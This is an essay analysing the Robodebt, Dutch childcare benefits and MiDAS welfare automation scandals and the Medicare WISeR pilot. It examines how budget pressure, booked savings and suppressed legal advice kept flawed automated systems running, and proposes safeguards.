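# Lessons from welfare automation scandals for deploying AI under institutional pressure

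## Three welfare systems that went on after the warnings

Governments base many welfare payments on the income people report, and some payments turn out too high. Agencies have matched computer records to find these overpayments since the mid-1980s (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023, *Robodebt*). In the 2010s, software in some places also began to decide, after finding a mismatch, that the person owed money or had committed fraud, and to send out the demand. This is called automated decision-making, which means using a computer system to make all or part of a decision about a person, either by fixed rules or by a model that has learned its rules from past cases.

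Three of these systems ended in scandal: Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands, and MiDAS in Michigan. All three produced large numbers of false positives, meaning people wrongly flagged as owing money or committing fraud. Plenty of government software is bad, but these systems are worth studying because officials received evidence of the errors while the systems were running and kept them running.

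### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, ran the program nicknamed Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. Officials called its main version Online Compliance Intervention. Australian law ties many benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held income totals for longer periods, usually a year. The department guessed each fortnight's earnings by spreading the tax office's total evenly over the period it covered, a method called income averaging. It then compared these guesses with what the person had reported at the time.

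Where the two differed, the department wrote to ask the person for an explanation, sometimes about wages from as far back as 2010. If the person did not supply enough information, the department treated the guess as fact and raised a debt. It collected the debt by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and hiring debt collectors.

Robodebt used no machine learning, only a fixed averaging rule simple enough to apply with a pocket calculator. Officials had seldom used averaging before 2015, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the income had been steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Automation let the department drop those conditions and apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The degree of automation varied over time. Staff worked through the early cases by hand,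 and the online system opened in July 2016. In early 2017 the minister in charge restored a manual step before the averaging but did not change the averaging itself.

The pressure behind the scheme was mainly to save money, but it was also political. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and was later prime minister, had presented himself as a "welfare cop". Cabinet adopted the scheme in the 2015 budget as the largest part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, although government lawyers had already doubted that averaging was lawful. By the start of 2017, public criticism was loud. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that its unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent by then. It said the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point, but the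 scheme continued for almost three more years.

Counts of the people affected differ, mostly because they cover different groups. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The class action had about 648,000 members because it also included roughly 202,000 people whose debts officials had worked out from evidence such as payslips and bank statements, and another 13,000 who had paid more than they turned out to owe. The royal commission's totals, as quoted by Clarke and colleagues, are slightly lower, at A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used a count of 526,000 people when he released the commission's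 report, and did not explain where it came from. The court's 433,000 is the best count of people against whom the government raised an unlawful debt.

Such totals leave out some of the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them, and it knew of a third death that appeared to have followed from one of the scheme's letters.

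In 2020 the government promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had collected. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle the class action, and the court approved that settlement in 2021. The royal commission of 2022 to 2023 then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class asked to reopen the case. Under a second settlement, which the parties signed in September 2025, the government pays up to A$548.5 million more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) divides that into A$475 million for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme, with no admission of liability.

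Federal Court judge Beach (2026) approved the settlement in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. People from whom the government collected an unlawful debt can take a flat A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. For the first time, people can also claim for a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt debt helped to cause that death. The law firm in charge expects to begin paying the individually assessed claims in mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), thirteen years after the scheme began.

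Robodebt failed to save money. The commission put the cost of building, running, suspending and unwinding it at A$971.391 million and the savings at A$406.196 million, a net cost of A$565.195 million. Albanese read out those figures at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). They exclude the wider economic and social costs, which the commission did not try to measure, and they predate the second settlement. Adding the maximum amount of that settlement brings the net cost to about A$1.1 billion. Clarke and colleagues arrive at about A$3 billion, but the commission's figure is safer to quote because the commission sets out the costs and savings separately.

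### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs in advance, based on information they provide, and settles the final amount later. Through much of the 2010s, it responded to small errors, such as a missing document or a contribution the parent had not fully paid, by demanding that parents repay the allowance for a whole year or several years. The sums often ran to tens of thousands of euros. Parents it labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could also lose the chance to repay in affordable instalments.

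Software played a narrower part here than in Australia, but the technology was more modern. From 2013 the administration used a risk classification model trained on past files to identify applications that were likely to be wrong. The model scored new applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores but could not see what had produced the scores. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

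The model helped choose whom to investigate, while the law, as officials and courts interpreted it, determined how much parents had to repay. Parents could also be investigated without being selected by the model, because fraud teams pursued whole groups who had used the same childcare agency. Accounts that blame the affair on an algorithm therefore overstate the model's role. Without the harsh recovery rules, a bad score would have led to a letter and some annoyance. Still, the model helped determine who went through a ruinous process, and foreign nationals were more likely to be among them.

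*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), a report by a committee of inquiry of the Dutch House of Representatives, traces where the pressure came from. Successive governments had cut the budgets of the agencies that pay benefits. Those agencies came to rely on "business cases", in which money from recovered benefits gave them an incentive to look for more fraud, even where there was none. The law had also stopped distinguishing mistakes from deliberate misuse, so very many cases looked like fraud. The committee found that members of parliament and journalists had helped to drive the hard line, and that the administrative courts had known how devastating the results were and had not protected people.

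The affair has no clear end date. The highest administrative court gave up its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but the inquiry warned in 2024 that the underlying patterns were still in place.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the recovery operation. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. For about 14,740 parents, a first check did not establish harm but a fuller review did. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has upheld 28 of the 31 discrimination complaints on which it has ruled.

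The ministry has budgeted €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028. The average basic award multiplied by the number of parents comes to less than a fifth of that. The rest has to cover further damages, the parents' debts, payments to children and former partners, help from municipalities, and the nearly 1,900 staff who run the operation.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system, which had cost about US$47 million, compared claimants' reports with employers' filings and treated any discrepancy as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using when the benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, MiDAS automatically issued a finding of fraud. Michigan law added a penalty of four times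 the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the agency collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

MiDAS also applied fixed rules. One, similar to a rule in Australia's Robodebt, let the software spread an employer's quarterly figure evenly over the weeks. But MiDAS went further than claiming a debt, as the Australian department had done, and made findings about claimants' intentions. For a time, those findings could go out without anyone looking at the file.

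Money and staffing were behind it. The state had borrowed billions of dollars from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits after the 2008 recession, and the agency shed roughly a third of its staff around the time the new system arrived. Fraud penalties went into a state fund. Claimants' lawyers soon met clients who had learned they were accused of fraud only when money went missing from their pay. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and their advocates sued in federal court.

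About 40,000 people had by then been accused of fraud. The agency reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong. It refunded about US$21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay a further US$20 million to settle a class action. Of the three cases, this one involved the least money but had the highest error rate.

### Institutional pressure

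In all three cases, someone had a reason not to stop the system. Institutional pressure means budget, political or competitive demands that make it hard for an organization to delay, change or stop a system. It can exist without anyone being ordered to do wrong. An official who halts the system has to explain a budget shortfall or a minister's embarrassment within weeks, while the harm from continuing falls on claimants and reaches the government years later, if at all.

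The Australian record is the fullest. The royal commission, as the Attorney-General's Department summarises it, described a powerful drive for savings and intense pressure on public servants, including senior ones. Because they felt they had to "just get it done", doubts about a half-developed proposal went unspoken or unheard. When the online system opened in 2016 with many faults, the focus on promised savings meant that stopping was never an option. By early 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had praised the scheme in public, and the commission concluded that much of his interest in repairing it lay in saving face. The government went on defending the scheme after it had become clear that it would never reach its savings target, which shows that a system can continue even when the financial case for it has failed.

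A rival explanation is incompetence. The judge who approved the first Australian settlement leaned that way. He saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. Beach, who had the royal commission's findings, took a much more critical view of what senior officials had known, especially from 2017 onward. Pressure is compatible with both readings because it gives people who suspect a problem a reason not to ask the question that would settle it. An organization can therefore be ignorant partly because its members would rather not know.

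We know only about the schemes that somebody exposed, and we know what happened inside Robodebt only because a later government gave a commission the power to compel documents. A similar plan that an agency's lawyers stopped at the drafting stage would not have led to an inquiry. Neither would a scheme that is still collecting false debts from people who pay without complaint. The three cases can show how safeguards fail under pressure, but not how often they fail. They probably make safeguards look weaker than they are, because they leave out the cases where safeguards worked.

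### Three questions to ask of a safeguard

Each of these governments had safeguards on paper, including lawyers, complaint lines, appeals, an ombudsman and a parliament. A system's sponsor is the minister, agency head or executive who wants the system and answers for its results. A safeguard is robust if it changes what the organization does even when the sponsor wants to continue with the system. Three questions help predict whether a safeguard will do that.

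In Australia, the system's sponsor was able to stop a legal review that might have shut the system down. In January 2017 the department's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging. The commission found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had officials stop work on his request.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, could open an inquiry into Robodebt without anyone's consent, and did so in 2017. But the Ombudsman could only make recommendations, so the departments were free to accept the minor fixes and keep using income averaging.

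A reviewer also needs to see the evidence. The Ombudsman's inquiry failed this test too, since the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn a decision on a person's benefits without anyone's permission, and they repeatedly rejected averaging. But each member saw only one person's file, and the tribunal had no system for publishing its first-round decisions, a gap the commission later recommended closing. A claimant could therefore win an appeal while the department kept sending the same demand to everyone else.

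## Setting the savings figure

By the time the Ombudsman or a tribunal member looked at a Robodebt debt, the government had already counted the money in its budget. This was a booked saving, a sum that a budget treats as saved or recovered before the system has produced it. Once a government has booked a saving, evidence that the system makes mistakes is also evidence of a budget shortfall, and the officials who receive that evidence are often the ones who would have to cover it.

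### How a forecast becomes a commitment

The prime minister, the treasurer and the finance minister begin an Australian budget by setting its priorities. Their departments then negotiate with the other agencies, and for decades they have demanded that agencies find savings every year and offset any new spending. *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, from the Australian National University (ANU), explains why this pushed the Department of Human Services to either cut its running costs or check recipients more strictly. The department paid benefits, but the separate Department of Social Services set benefit policy, so Human Services could not offer to change who qualified for a payment.

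Human Services offered compliance measures, the budget's name for extra checks on whether people are receiving the right amount. The Department of Social Services estimated what each measure would save, using a method it had agreed with the finance department. The government then gave Human Services money to do the checking and subtracted the expected saving from its forecast of welfare spending. The rest of the budget then relied on the lower forecast. If an official later wanted to stop the checks because they produced false debts, the change counted as new spending, and someone had to find the money for it.

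Robodebt came out of a 2015–16 budget measure called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) report *Management of selected fraud prevention and compliance Budget measures* states that Human Services received A$204.8 million for the measure and undertook to return A$1,663.4 million, about eight times as much. Only A$1,075.2 million of that was cash. The larger figure includes debts as soon as the department raises them, while the cash figure includes money only when it arrives. A false debt therefore added to the larger figure just as a true one did, until someone cancelled it.

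The proposal to Cabinet did not mention the legal doubts, and it went through "with remarkable speed", according to a passage of the royal commission's report reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). The government then planned further savings before it knew whether the first forecast was right. Its mid-year budget update for 2015–16 added three more compliance measures, one of them an extension of the original, with projected net savings of A$1.9 billion. In December 2016 it announced another package, partly built on the 2015 measure, which gave Human Services A$498 million and was projected to save a net A$3.7 billion by 2020. A month later the department's acting head asked for the legal advice that his superior had officials drop. By then, advice that averaging was unlawful would have threatened several rounds of savings.

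Missed targets also created pressure to widen the scheme. In early 2017, critics wanted the government to halt the data matching until it could deal with the false debts. *Families, pensioners and disabled next on Centrelink's hit list*, in *The Canberra Times*, reported that budget tables instead showed a plan to extend the scheme to more than 2.5 million age pensioners and about 800,000 disability pensioners. Cabinet documents later leaked to Guardian Australia projected that the scheme would fall A$600 million short of a promised A$2.1 billion. *Over-65s robo-debt's next target?*, published by YourLifeChoices, reported that the government was considering making up the shortfall by pursuing over-65s and other sensitive groups whom officials had originally excluded from the matching. This would have removed a protection for vulnerable people in order to meet a savings target.

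The cash collected fell far short of the forecasts. In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, which appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Centrelink's compliance program*, the department reported A$1,935.3 million in savings on the broader measure for the four years to June 2019, but only A$713.5 million in cash, against A$606 million in costs. In the first year the programme cost more than it collected. These totals cover all the compliance measures, not only the averaged debts, so they make Robodebt look better than it was. The department still expected another A$2,115.7 million over the following three years, from 1.6 million further reviews.

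The government stopped averaging that November. In its final estimate, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme put the scheme's savings at A$406 million, less than a quarter of the amount booked in 2015. Its report includes a chapter on the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings.

Better reporting might have exposed the gap sooner. The ANAO examined seven compliance measures from 2012–13 to 2015–16, including the first year of Robodebt, and concluded that four had missed their savings targets. Human Services replied that it had beaten the combined target by A$210 million. Both used largely the same data and differed mainly in method. Human Services had no system that could show how much cash it had recovered for most of the measures, and the Department of Social Services, whose budget carried the savings, had not taken responsibility for checking whether they were achieved. A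 minister who asked in 2016 whether the scheme was saving money therefore could not have got a reliable answer.

### Priergaard's case against the budget process

In *Not my debt* (August 2024), Jacob Priergaard argues that Robodebt was the latest in a series of compliance measures that officials had been building up for about thirty years. He traces the history of three arrangements that, he argues, together produced a new measure almost every year: the budget rules on offsets, the split between the department that made welfare policy and the one that delivered it, and Human Services' own framework for fraud and compliance work. Officials came to regard data matching as the least harmful way to find the money, and they automated it gradually. By 2015 they took it for granted that they would add another compliance measure and were only deciding which one.

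He therefore concludes that the royal commission's recommendations, which focus on legal process and oversight, are not enough to prevent a repeat. He wants changes to the offset rules and to the division between policy and delivery.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme bear out much of that criticism. Six of the 57 concern the budget process. Four of those would make legal risks visible to ministers, and the other two would have the welfare departments document the assumptions behind a forecast saving and give them to the finance department to test. None would change the offset rule. The ANAO had made almost the same recommendation about documenting assumptions years earlier, and both departments had agreed to it. The commission did call for an immediate review of how the government divides up its welfare agencies, so it had noticed one of Priergaard's three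 causes.

A history of one country can't support his stronger claim, that reform will fail unless it reaches the budget rules. Thirty years of offsets produced many compliance measures but only one scheme like Robodebt. Automating the whole chain, from calculation to debt notice, was new in 2015, and even according to the ANU's summary of his work, the institutions did not make the scheme inevitable. A rule that put legal advice before Cabinet might well have stopped this proposal, but Human Services would still have had the same gap to fill and the same few ways to fill it.

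Governments still include expected savings from compliance measures in their budgets. Australia's 2026–27 budget includes A$674.1 million in savings over four years from reducing fraud and non-compliance in public health and medicines spending, according to Mallesons' *Australian federal budget 2026–27 tax compliance*. Encouragingly, the government is spending A$745.1 million on the measure and the systems behind it, and, unlike Robodebt, it is not being presented as returning eight dollars for each dollar spent.

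### When recoveries pay for the work

An Australian official who stopped Robodebt would have left a gap in the national budget. In the Netherlands, the financial pressure fell more directly on investigators, because anti-fraud work had to pay for itself. The "business cases" that the parliamentary inquiry criticised weighed the cost of enforcement against the benefits it would recover. Harsh rules bring in more money under this arrangement, because demanding a whole year's childcare allowance recovers far more than demanding the one contribution a parent failed to document, while the investigation costs about the same. It is hard to say how much of the harshness came from this incentive, since parliament wanted a hard line anyway and the courts upheld it.

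Michigan's incentive came from penalties. A claimant who received US$2,000 too much through an honest mistake owed US$2,000. If the agency called it fraud, a fourfold penalty added US$8,000 before interest, and the penalty money went into a state fund. The penalty depended on the claimant's intentions, which were the part of the decision MiDAS was least able to get right, since a mismatch between two sets of records doesn't show why they differ. An agency in that position has to pay for every careful review and loses penalty income whenever the review finds an innocent explanation.

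### WISeR

A US pilot pays private companies a share of the money they stop the government from spending. It covers traditional Medicare, the original form of the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, which has rarely required doctors to seek approval before treating a patient. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model began on 1 January 2026 in six states and runs until the end of 2031. It applies to certain services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have their bill held for review afterwards. One technology company in each state reviews the requests and bills with the help of AI.

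The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the payment rules in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). A company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal, CMS takes the average amount that Medicare recently paid for that treatment in the state and reduces it by the share of claims that Medicare's existing contractors were already refusing in 2025, since the company did not produce that saving. The company gets 25 per cent of the remainder, adjusted for quality. If Medicare paid an average of US$4,000 for the treatment and contractors refused one claim in ten, a refusal earns the company US$900 before the quality adjustment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026), contrasts this with Medicare's ordinary contractors, which CMS pays for the cost of their reviews.

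The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the protections CMS has built in. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician. The company pays to handle each resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company. If a doctor or patient wins an appeal, the company loses its payment for that case, and CMS recovers any money already paid. Doctors with at least ten requests and a 90 per cent approval rate can earn an exemption from the whole process.

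The clawback is better than anything in Robodebt, where a false debt cost the department nothing until years later. But it only returns the company to where it would have been if it had approved the treatment, and it depends on somebody challenging the refusal. When resubmission fails, the doctor must provide the treatment, bill for it and have Medicare refuse the claim before anyone can appeal, and few people will take that risk over an expensive procedure. The company keeps its payment for every wrong refusal that nobody contests. The quality adjustment does little to offset this, because even the worst score cuts the payment by only 10 per cent, or US$90 of the US$900 in the example above.

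Results from 2026 are patchy and mostly unfavourable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. Companies often missed the 72-hour limit for a reply, and one request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, a November Newsweek article by Hanson, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told Virtix that its refusals showed patterns "that raise questions" and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, the company in Ohio. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start. Hospitals in Washington State said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for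 procedures they used to complete in about two.

None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. The refusal rate would also be high if CMS is right that many of these treatments are wasteful, and hospitals have a financial interest in criticizing refusals because they lose income from them. The missing figure is the share of refusals that are reversed on review. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, from Becker's, describes a letter in which members of Congress asked CMS for figures on appeals and overturned decisions and complained that it had not released comprehensive data. The savings may also be smaller than hoped. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because skin substitutes account for the vast majority of the spending, and their cost has grown largely through higher prices.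 Refusing individual requests does not lower those prices.

The effect of launching an unfinished system depends heavily on what it does by default. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. With that default, the pressure to launch cost Medicare some savings. Under Robodebt's opposite default, a person who supplied too little information got a debt.

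WISeR's future now depends on Congress. In May 2026 the GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a bill that would ban funding for it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

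### A worked example

Suppose an agency plans to send 100,000 debt notices averaging $2,000 each, and the government budgets for $200 million in savings. Then 30 per cent of the notices prove wrong, and the agency refunds anything those people paid. The other 70,000 debts are valid and worth $140 million, of which the agency recovers 60 per cent, or $84 million. Handling all 100,000 cases at $300 each costs $30 million. Complaints, appeals and corrections cost a further $500 for each wrong case, or $15 million in total. The net gain is $39 million, less than a fifth of the budgeted savings.

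False positives explain only part of the shortfall. Even with no errors, the programme would net $90 million, less than the booked figure, which doesn't account for people who never pay or the cost of running the scheme. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption varies and the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Effect on the net gain | Gain falls to zero at |
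|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notices that are wrong | 30% | −$1.7m for each extra percentage point | 53% |
| Share of valid debt recovered | 60% | −$1.4m for each percentage point lost | 32% |
| Handling cost per case | $300 | −$1m for each extra $10 | $690 |
| Further cost per wrong case | $500 | −$3m for each extra $100 | $1,800 |

The error rate matters most, because each wrong notice loses the $1,200 that the agency would on average have recovered from a valid debt and adds $500 in costs. At Michigan's 93 per cent error rate, this programme would lose $68 million. A one-point fall in the recovery rate does nearly as much harm as a one-point rise in the error rate. Forecasters should probably worry about recovery too, because cash receipts in Australia came to about 37 per cent of the reported savings. If the agency in the example recovered valid debts at that rate, its gain would shrink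 to about $7 million.

The cost of each wrong case is the easiest number to underestimate, because most of it arrives after the programme has ended. The two Robodebt settlements total as much as A$660 million, or about A$1,500 for each of the 433,000 people with an unlawful debt, on top of their refunds. The average Dutch award was €40,400. If each of the 30,000 wrong notices in the example cost the same number of dollars, the total would be $1.2 billion.

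### Firm targets and honest ones

Finance ministries have good reasons to insist on firm figures. Without them, ministers who want to spend would fund it with savings that may never appear, and agencies could always offer a vague offset. Some overpayments are real, and leaving them alone also costs money. Australia's Department of Finance counts A$114.1 billion in savings and redirected spending since 2022, and no government could budget on that scale if every agency merely hoped to deliver its share. Targets also make failure visible, and the ANAO could report that four measures had fallen short only because their targets had been written down.

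Not everyone at the centre of government pushed for Robodebt's savings. Cabinet documents from before the scheme became policy show that senior ministers had serious misgivings about its financial assumptions and the value of constant compliance drives, according to *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live* (Bajkowski, 2022).

However, a firm figure need not be optimistic. The caution that makes a finance ministry distrust soft offsets is also a reason to distrust a forecast saving from a system that nobody has run. The most cautious course is to book nothing until a pilot has measured the error rate. In the example, checking 1,000 randomly chosen cases against payslips would measure that rate to within about three percentage points, which would reduce the uncertainty it adds to the savings figure to about $5 million either way. At $300 a case, the checks would cost about $300,000. The main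 drawback is delay, because an agency that needs an offset this year cannot use a saving that will be ready next year. A pilot would also reveal little about how much money the agency would recover, since people take years to repay.

A government that will not wait could publish a range and budget for only the lowest figure. If the agency in the example believed that between 10 and 50 per cent of its notices might be wrong, its forecast should run from $5 million to $73 million. If the budget counted on only $5 million, nobody would have much reason to defend the system against its critics. Many such programmes would then look hardly worth starting, and the government would see this before it sent any notices.

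Deducting the cost of errors from a programme's reported savings would change the agency's incentives while the programme is running. The agency would subtract refunds, appeal costs and compensation in the year it discovered the errors, and set money aside for errors it had not yet found. WISeR's clawback is a partial version of this. To be effective, the deduction has to include errors that nobody appeals, estimated from a random sample of decisions. Otherwise an agency could improve its accounts by making appeals harder. Managers might respond by not looking for errors, so someone else should draw the sample.

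The hardest change is to separate the people who need the saving from the people who judge whether it is real. In Australia, Human Services both had to deliver the savings and reported on them. The royal commission proposed giving the finance department the evidence behind the forecast. This would help, but the finance department needs the budget to add up, so it has a stake of its own. Australia's auditor-general and Parliamentary Budget Office have no such stake, and either could certify a forecast before the government books it, although neither would be well placed to judge whether the scheme was lawful.

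## Handling legal advice and staff warnings

In November 2014, four months before Cabinet's budget committee approved Robodebt, the Department of Social Services asked its own lawyers about the plan, which Human Services was developing. They advised that averaging income in this way did not accord with the law. Other lawyers raised the same doubt over the next four years, but averaging continued. Officials failed to act on the warnings in several ways, each of which leaves its own evidence in the files that a reviewer could find while a system is still running.

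### From the lawyers to Cabinet

Social Services seems to have kept the November advice to itself at first. According to the legal magazine LSJ's summary of the royal commission's report, there is no evidence that anyone passed it to Human Services at the time. The concern had reached Human Services by 16 January 2015, when a brief to its minister, Marise Payne, raised a possible need for legislation. The document that Scott Morrison signed on 20 February to let the two departments develop the proposal also raised it.

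Less than five weeks later, the warning had gone. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission, reconstructs what happened. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary who ran the project at Human Services, told her counterpart at Social Services, Serena Wilson, that Morrison wanted a version that needed no legislation. (Morrison denied having said so, and the investigators believed him.) Wilson replied that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a manager under Golightly, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had a subordinate change the wording to match, including a statement that the way of assessing income would not change, although the plan itself stayed the same.

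Wilson believed the assurance. Several of her staff knew before ministers met that averaging was still the core of the plan. By then, however, they or their superiors had accepted Human Services' view that it was legal if people had a chance to respond first. The proposal that went to ministers on 25 March did not mention averaging, and its checklist stated that no legislation was needed.

Anyone who compared the February and March documents would have seen that a legal warning had been removed, with no new legal advice to explain why. The costings were a clearer warning sign, because Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand and the proposal was for about 867,000 over three years. Without averaging, the department would have needed far more staff, yet the projected savings did not change. If a department says it has redesigned a system to meet a legal objection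 but projects the same savings, a reviewer should suspect that the design has not changed.

### A narrower question

Wilson learned in January 2017 that Human Services was averaging income after all. The department now described this as averaging "as a last resort", which before Robodebt had meant that an officer had looked for payslips and other evidence and found too little, but now meant that a person had not answered a letter.

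Wilson asked her department's lawyers whether averaging could be used as a last resort, and on 24 January they told her that it could. The royal commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced its conclusion. Social Services now held two conflicting pieces of advice and could rely on the more convenient one.

To judge such advice, a reviewer also needs the instructions, the message in which officials described the system to the lawyer. The instructions for the 2014 advice described essentially the scheme that later operated, including the opportunity to respond, so officials could not fairly dismiss that advice as about a different plan. Favourable advice needs the same check, because it does not cover the system if the instructions describe a more careful process than the one in use.

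### Advice that nobody ordered

Human Services' own lawyers were working on the question the same month, after the department's acting head asked about the scheme's legal basis. They drafted a paper and prepared instructions for the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's in-house law firm, where a lawyer was ready to advise. An early draft of the paper recommended getting that advice, but the version that reached the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, left out the recommendation.

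On 21 January, after a press report about a possible class action, Golightly emailed Musolino and another executive. She doubted that they needed formal outside advice yet and wrote, "Just want to be ready with something but not scare the horses." Musolino replied that no existing advice covered the whole process and that they could consider getting some. Two days later, Musolino recommended a full legal review if the department wanted assurance, and listed seven questions for it, including whether averaging a person's income was lawful when the department had no other information about that income. Golightly in effect rejected the review.

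The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejects the royal commission's finding that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, stopped the legal work, and the evidence better supports the Anti-Corruption Commission's account. Emails show that the lawyers kept drafting for three days after Campbell returned from leave on 10 January. The lawyers who testified did not recall an order to stop. On 20 January, Campbell wrote that the department had to make sure the scheme was lawful.

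The safeguard failed in much the same way on either account, since Golightly also sponsored the scheme. The lawyers believed they could not go to the Government Solicitor until the branch running Robodebt asked them to, so the people with the most to lose from the advice decided whether anyone sought it.

Ministers could also have asked for legal advice on the scheme. The royal commission thought Christian Porter, who succeeded Morrison as social services minister, should at least have told his department to show him any it held, the Goulburn Post reported.

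Even when nobody requests legal advice, a reviewer may well find records of early steps towards getting it. Human Services had unsent instructions to the Government Solicitor, a series of drafts from which a recommendation was dropped, and an email proposing to discuss the "pros and cons" of more advice. Neither Musolino nor the other executive could remember whether that discussion took place.

### Reports that stayed in draft

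In February 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to find out what was going wrong with the scheme and how to fix it. The contract was worth nearly A$1 million and required a final report. PwC delivered a draft on 4 May and presented slides to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May. The department then indicated that the slides were enough and paid the rest of the fee. PwC dropped the report when it was almost complete. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said that a PwC partner's evidence about this "challenges credulity", according to The New Daily (2023). She suggested that the department had given PwC "a nod and a wink" to bury the report.

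Holmes concluded that Campbell had stopped the report because it was damaging. The draft showed that the scheme had failed, that it would not deliver its savings and that a significant percentage of its debts were inaccurate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks Golightly probably made the decision, and did so because a separate report might have leaked or come out through a freedom of information request. It found that the slides had told Tudge much the same things, but they were attached to a Cabinet submission and so were likely to stay secret.

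This account is shakier than the one about the legal advice. The PwC partner most likely to have received the message could not remember receiving it, and accepted that it might have come from Campbell. Golightly had died before either inquiry could question her. The evidence that the slides were as frank as the report came largely from a Human Services manager who had worked on the project. If he is right, that hardly helps the government, because Tudge would have known in May 2017 that the scheme was failing, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

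In 2018, Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz about averaging, and the firm's draft advice concluded that using it to raise debts was unlawful. Allyson Essex, a branch manager, testified that she told her superior in August 2018 that the department had advice "that it's not legal". The department did not have the advice finalised or act on it, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

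Unfinished work of this kind is probably the easiest for an auditor to find, because someone has usually paid for it. The PwC file contained a contract for a report and a record of full payment, but no report. An auditor could find cases like the Clayton Utz draft by comparing a department's bills from law firms with the final advice on its files, without knowing welfare law.

### Warnings that met with reassurance

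Frontline staff at Human Services could see the errors in the cases they handled. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers and wrote directly to Campbell in early 2017. Understanding her warning required no legal training, because she was describing debts that were wrong. At the time, the department's standard reply to critics was that it had not changed how it calculated debts.

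Witnesses told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that Golightly bullied her staff and that few of them would bring her news she did not want to hear. A complaint from junior staff therefore had to pass through managers who had good reason to soften it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and that managers have a process for responding to what those staff report.

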